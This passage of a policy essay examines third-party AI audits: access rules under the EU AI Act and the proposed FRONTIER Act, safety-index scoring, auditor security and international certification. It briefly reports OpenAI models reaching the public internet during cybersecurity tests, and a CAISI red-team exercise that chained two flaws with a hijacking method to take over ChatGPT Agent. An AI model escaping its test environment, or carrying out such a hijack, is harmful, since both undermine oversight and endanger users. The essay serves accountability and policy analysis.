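The cap would also have to expire. A company can change a model within days of an audit, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and want the finding to lapse when those conditions no longer apply. A company that admitted auditors in March and refused them in June could then not keep advertising the March result after replacing the model.

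However, an assurance level measures how hard the auditors looked, not what they found. A company might boast of a level 2 audit that uncovered serious problems, so the level should always appear next to the conclusion. Companies can also currently describe their audits more or less as they like, and the cap has little force unless someone important cares about it. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require audits when they buy AI systems, which would give companies a financial reason to open the logs.

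### Scoring silence as failure

Public rankings put pressure on companies without any new law. Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index, for example, gives AI companies points only for information they disclose. That is fair in an index meant to measure transparency, but it is harder to defend in an index of safety, because a company that discloses little may still have safe systems.

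The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, publishes a safety index. One of its tables compares what eight companies disclosed about outside testing of their models. The entries for Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud read "Not Mentioned".

There is a decent argument for marking down companies that stay silent. The Future of Life Institute also surveys companies, and the questionnaire behind its July 2025 index let them tick a box to say they had commissioned no outside testing before release (Future of Life Institute (2025) published the answers). A company with good tests to report could do so with almost no effort, so the unraveling argument, that silence suggests bad news, applies fairly well. If silence earned the same grade as an unknown, companies with bad news would always choose it.

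But the three silent companies were in different positions. Anyone can download the Meta and DeepSeek models in the table, Llama 4 and R1, so outside researchers can study their internal workings without asking permission. Most of OpenAI's auditors can't study the internal workings of its models. Alibaba's model, Qwen3-Max, can't be downloaded, so Alibaba's silence leaves outsiders knowing much less. Giving all three companies a zero would hide this difference. The score would also be a poor guide to how dangerous the models are, since a company may not respond because its lawyers are cautious or because it didn't think the survey was worth its time.

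Scoring silence as failure can also reward empty answers. xAI told the institute that it had commissioned outside testing but didn't name the testers. If that answer scores higher than silence, companies will learn to make claims that nobody can check.

A ranking could avoid most of this unfairness by giving a range. Suppose a company earns 50 of the 80 points for which there is evidence and says nothing about the other 20. If silence counts as failure, it scores 50 out of 100. A score of "50 to 70" would show readers how much depends on the missing answers, and the company could still raise the lower figure by answering.

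### Compelling access

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose AI model and evaluate it, either itself or through independent experts it appoints. It can do this when a company's documents aren't enough to show that it is complying with the law, or to investigate risks serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. It can ask for access through the model's normal interface or by other technical means, including the source code. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies that intentionally or negligently fail to provide access. The fine can be up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

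The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, adds a role for private auditors. As the Future of Life Institute summarises it, signatories must have qualified outside evaluators assess their models for the most serious risks. They must also give the evaluators adequate access, which can include the model's internal calculations and the version with the fewest safeguards. A company can skip the outside assessment if it has already shown that the model is as safe as a comparable one, or if it can't find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts. The second exception could become a loophole, because a company's terms might be so restrictive that no good evaluator will accept them.

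The United States has no equivalent federal law. The main proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. Its toughest rules would apply to companies that have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. Each would have to hire a verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department and give it access to all the records, systems and staff "reasonably necessary" for its work. The verifier would report to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months, so the company couldn't keep a bad report from officials. The verifier would also have to describe any important limit on its access, which would make the best part of Apollo's contract a legal requirement.

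Under the American bill, a company that refused access would face a fine of up to $1 million per violation per day, which may be too little to deter refusal. A company with an annual turnover of $20 billion could face an EU fine of $600 million, and the maximum fine for a single violation of the American bill would take 600 days to reach that amount. If a new model earned $10 million a day and the company expected an audit to stop it, the company would make more money by refusing access and paying the fine. The bill would also let the attorney general ask a court to order the company to comply, which is a stronger remedy.

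The bill sensibly doesn't treat a refusal as proof of danger. The commerce secretary could suspend a model only after finding that it presented an imminent catastrophic risk, though a preliminary finding would allow a suspension of up to 45 days. A company that shut out its verifier would face a fine, but officials would need other evidence before they could suspend its model.

The bill is unlikely to pass in its July form. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is rewriting it and may go ahead without Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to the changes. The original would have stopped states from adding their own audit rules. Stricter state laws would survive under an outline Trahan released on 19 November, but she hasn't published the full text (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Any bill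 that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Ted Lieu, a member of their incoming House leadership, is drafting a separate bill on testing and audits (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026).

Congress can also subpoena evidence without passing a new law, and Senator Ed Markey suggested on election night that Democrats would issue many subpoenas. Lawsuits such as California's case against OpenAI can also force a company to hand over documents, and a court can hold it against the company if it destroys them. Subpoenas and lawsuits are better for investigating a known incident than for checking a new model. They produce emails and testimony, usually after the harm, and investigators can't use those to test what a model can do.

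Legal duties also don't cover anything that lawmakers didn't define carefully. Goyal and colleagues point out that OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face didn't trigger California's reporting rule. That rule covers incidents involving death, injury or catastrophic risk, and the breach began in an evaluation.

### Taking away the excuse

A company that refuses auditors access on security grounds may be right to do so. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists seven kinds of security risk that outside auditors can create. Someone might steal the model, reconstruct its abilities from its answers, tamper with it, or learn how to get around its safeguards. Auditors might also expose information by accident, lose their passwords to a hacker, or keep their access after the work has ended. Google, which has an interest in taking these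 risks seriously, supported the project, but the experts consulted included evaluators as well as AI companies.

Auditing can be dangerous even when everyone is honest. OpenAI has disclosed that its models reached the public internet during cybersecurity tests in which outside evaluators used versions with reduced safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute ran one of these tests.

Managed access can reduce many of these risks. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) lists several options, including clean rooms, where auditors can examine sensitive material but not take it away, and limits on how long and how fast they can use a system. The FRONTIER Act would require annual audits, and would let companies require auditors to work on company premises and forbid them to copy documents or take notes.

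These measures protect some secrets much better than others. Suppose a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, fill a terabyte, and an auditor runs tests on the company's own computers and takes out only the results. If the company limited those results to 10 megabytes a day, smuggling out the weights would take about 270 years. But the most valuable idea in the company's training method might fit on one page, which an auditor could read and remember. A company therefore has a weak excuse for refusing tests of a model's internals on its own computers, but a better one for refusing to explain how it trained the model.

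Auditors also need protection from the company. *Position* (2025), a paper on privacy in AI evaluations, points out that each side may need information the other wants to keep private. If a company can read an auditor's test questions, it can train its model to pass them. The EU code therefore bars signatories from storing or analysing evaluators' tests without permission.

An auditor working on the company's computers also has to know that those computers are running the real model. The company could swap in a safer one or fake some of the answers. Technical checks can make this harder, but Brundage and colleagues think auditors can't yet rule out serious deception. That limit applies even in a clean room secure enough to protect the company's secrets.

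An offer of secure access also tests whether a company's stated security concern is genuine, but the offer has to be real, and someone has to pay for it. A small developer may not be able to afford a clean room, and its refusal would then show only that it was short of money.

### Whether access should be voluntary

AI companies have a good case for negotiating access with auditors instead of having the law impose it. Testing methods change quickly, and a company and an auditor who trust each other can redesign a test in an afternoon. Companies may also be more candid with a partner than with someone whose report could get them fined. If access were a legal duty, a company's lawyers might decide what "reasonably necessary" means and supply only that.

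Voluntary access has also helped auditors find security flaws. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use a computer on someone's behalf. OpenAI voluntarily gave CAISI early access, which helped the testers understand how the system worked. They found two new security flaws and at first thought attackers couldn't exploit them. They then combined the flaws with a method for hijacking the AI agent, and the attack worked about half the time. A successful attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites.

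Critics reply that voluntary access lasts only as long as the company wants it to. The company can choose its auditors, limit their questions and decide not to invite them back. The White House accord doesn't change this, because it doesn't appoint a common auditor, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Basu's (2026) summary of the terms, in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, includes "police yourselves".

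A legal duty to admit auditors would also help companies that want to be open, because their secretive competitors could no longer avoid bad publicity by refusing inspection. Such a duty need not lock in particular testing methods. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the FRONTIER Act for licensing organisations to judge companies' safety plans instead of writing technical standards into the law.

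Voluntary access works well when a company wants the answer as much as the auditor does. OpenAI and CAISI both wanted to find the flaws in ChatGPT Agent, since hackers exploiting them would have hurt OpenAI's customers. Voluntary access works badly for records of past incidents, which may help the public but also the company's opponents in court. The critics have the better argument about these records, where access matters most. A law could guarantee access to them and a minimum set of tests, and let companies and auditors agree on more. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) quotes Congressman Sam Liccardo as saying that large developers and safety advocates both support outside audits in principle. They are likely to disagree most about who sets the limits.

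### When a government refuses

No domestic law can make a foreign government open its data centres. If countries agreed to limit dangerous AI development, each would want to check that the others were complying. Satellites and electricity records can help locate a large data centre, but they reveal little about what its computers are doing. Inspectors would probably need the government's cooperation to find that out.

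*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Robert Trager and colleagues, 2023) proposes one way to respond to an uncooperative government. A new international organisation would certify countries, rather than companies, that meet minimum standards for overseeing AI. Member countries would ban imports of goods made using an uncertified country's AI, and could also stop selling that country specialised chips.

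A government that kept inspectors out of its data centres would presumably struggle to get certified, because it couldn't show that it was enforcing the standards. The other countries wouldn't have to prove that it was training a forbidden model. Like the American law on goods from Xinjiang, the scheme would penalise the lack of assurance itself. An innocent government with secrets to protect would face the same penalty as a guilty one, so managed access would matter here too.

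The threat would work best on countries that need foreign chips and foreign customers. It would be weaker against the United States and China, which have huge markets of their own and which other countries would most want to inspect. The proposal also covers only civilian AI, so a government could keep inspectors out of a data centre by calling it military, as North Korea did with its suspected nuclear waste stores in 1993.
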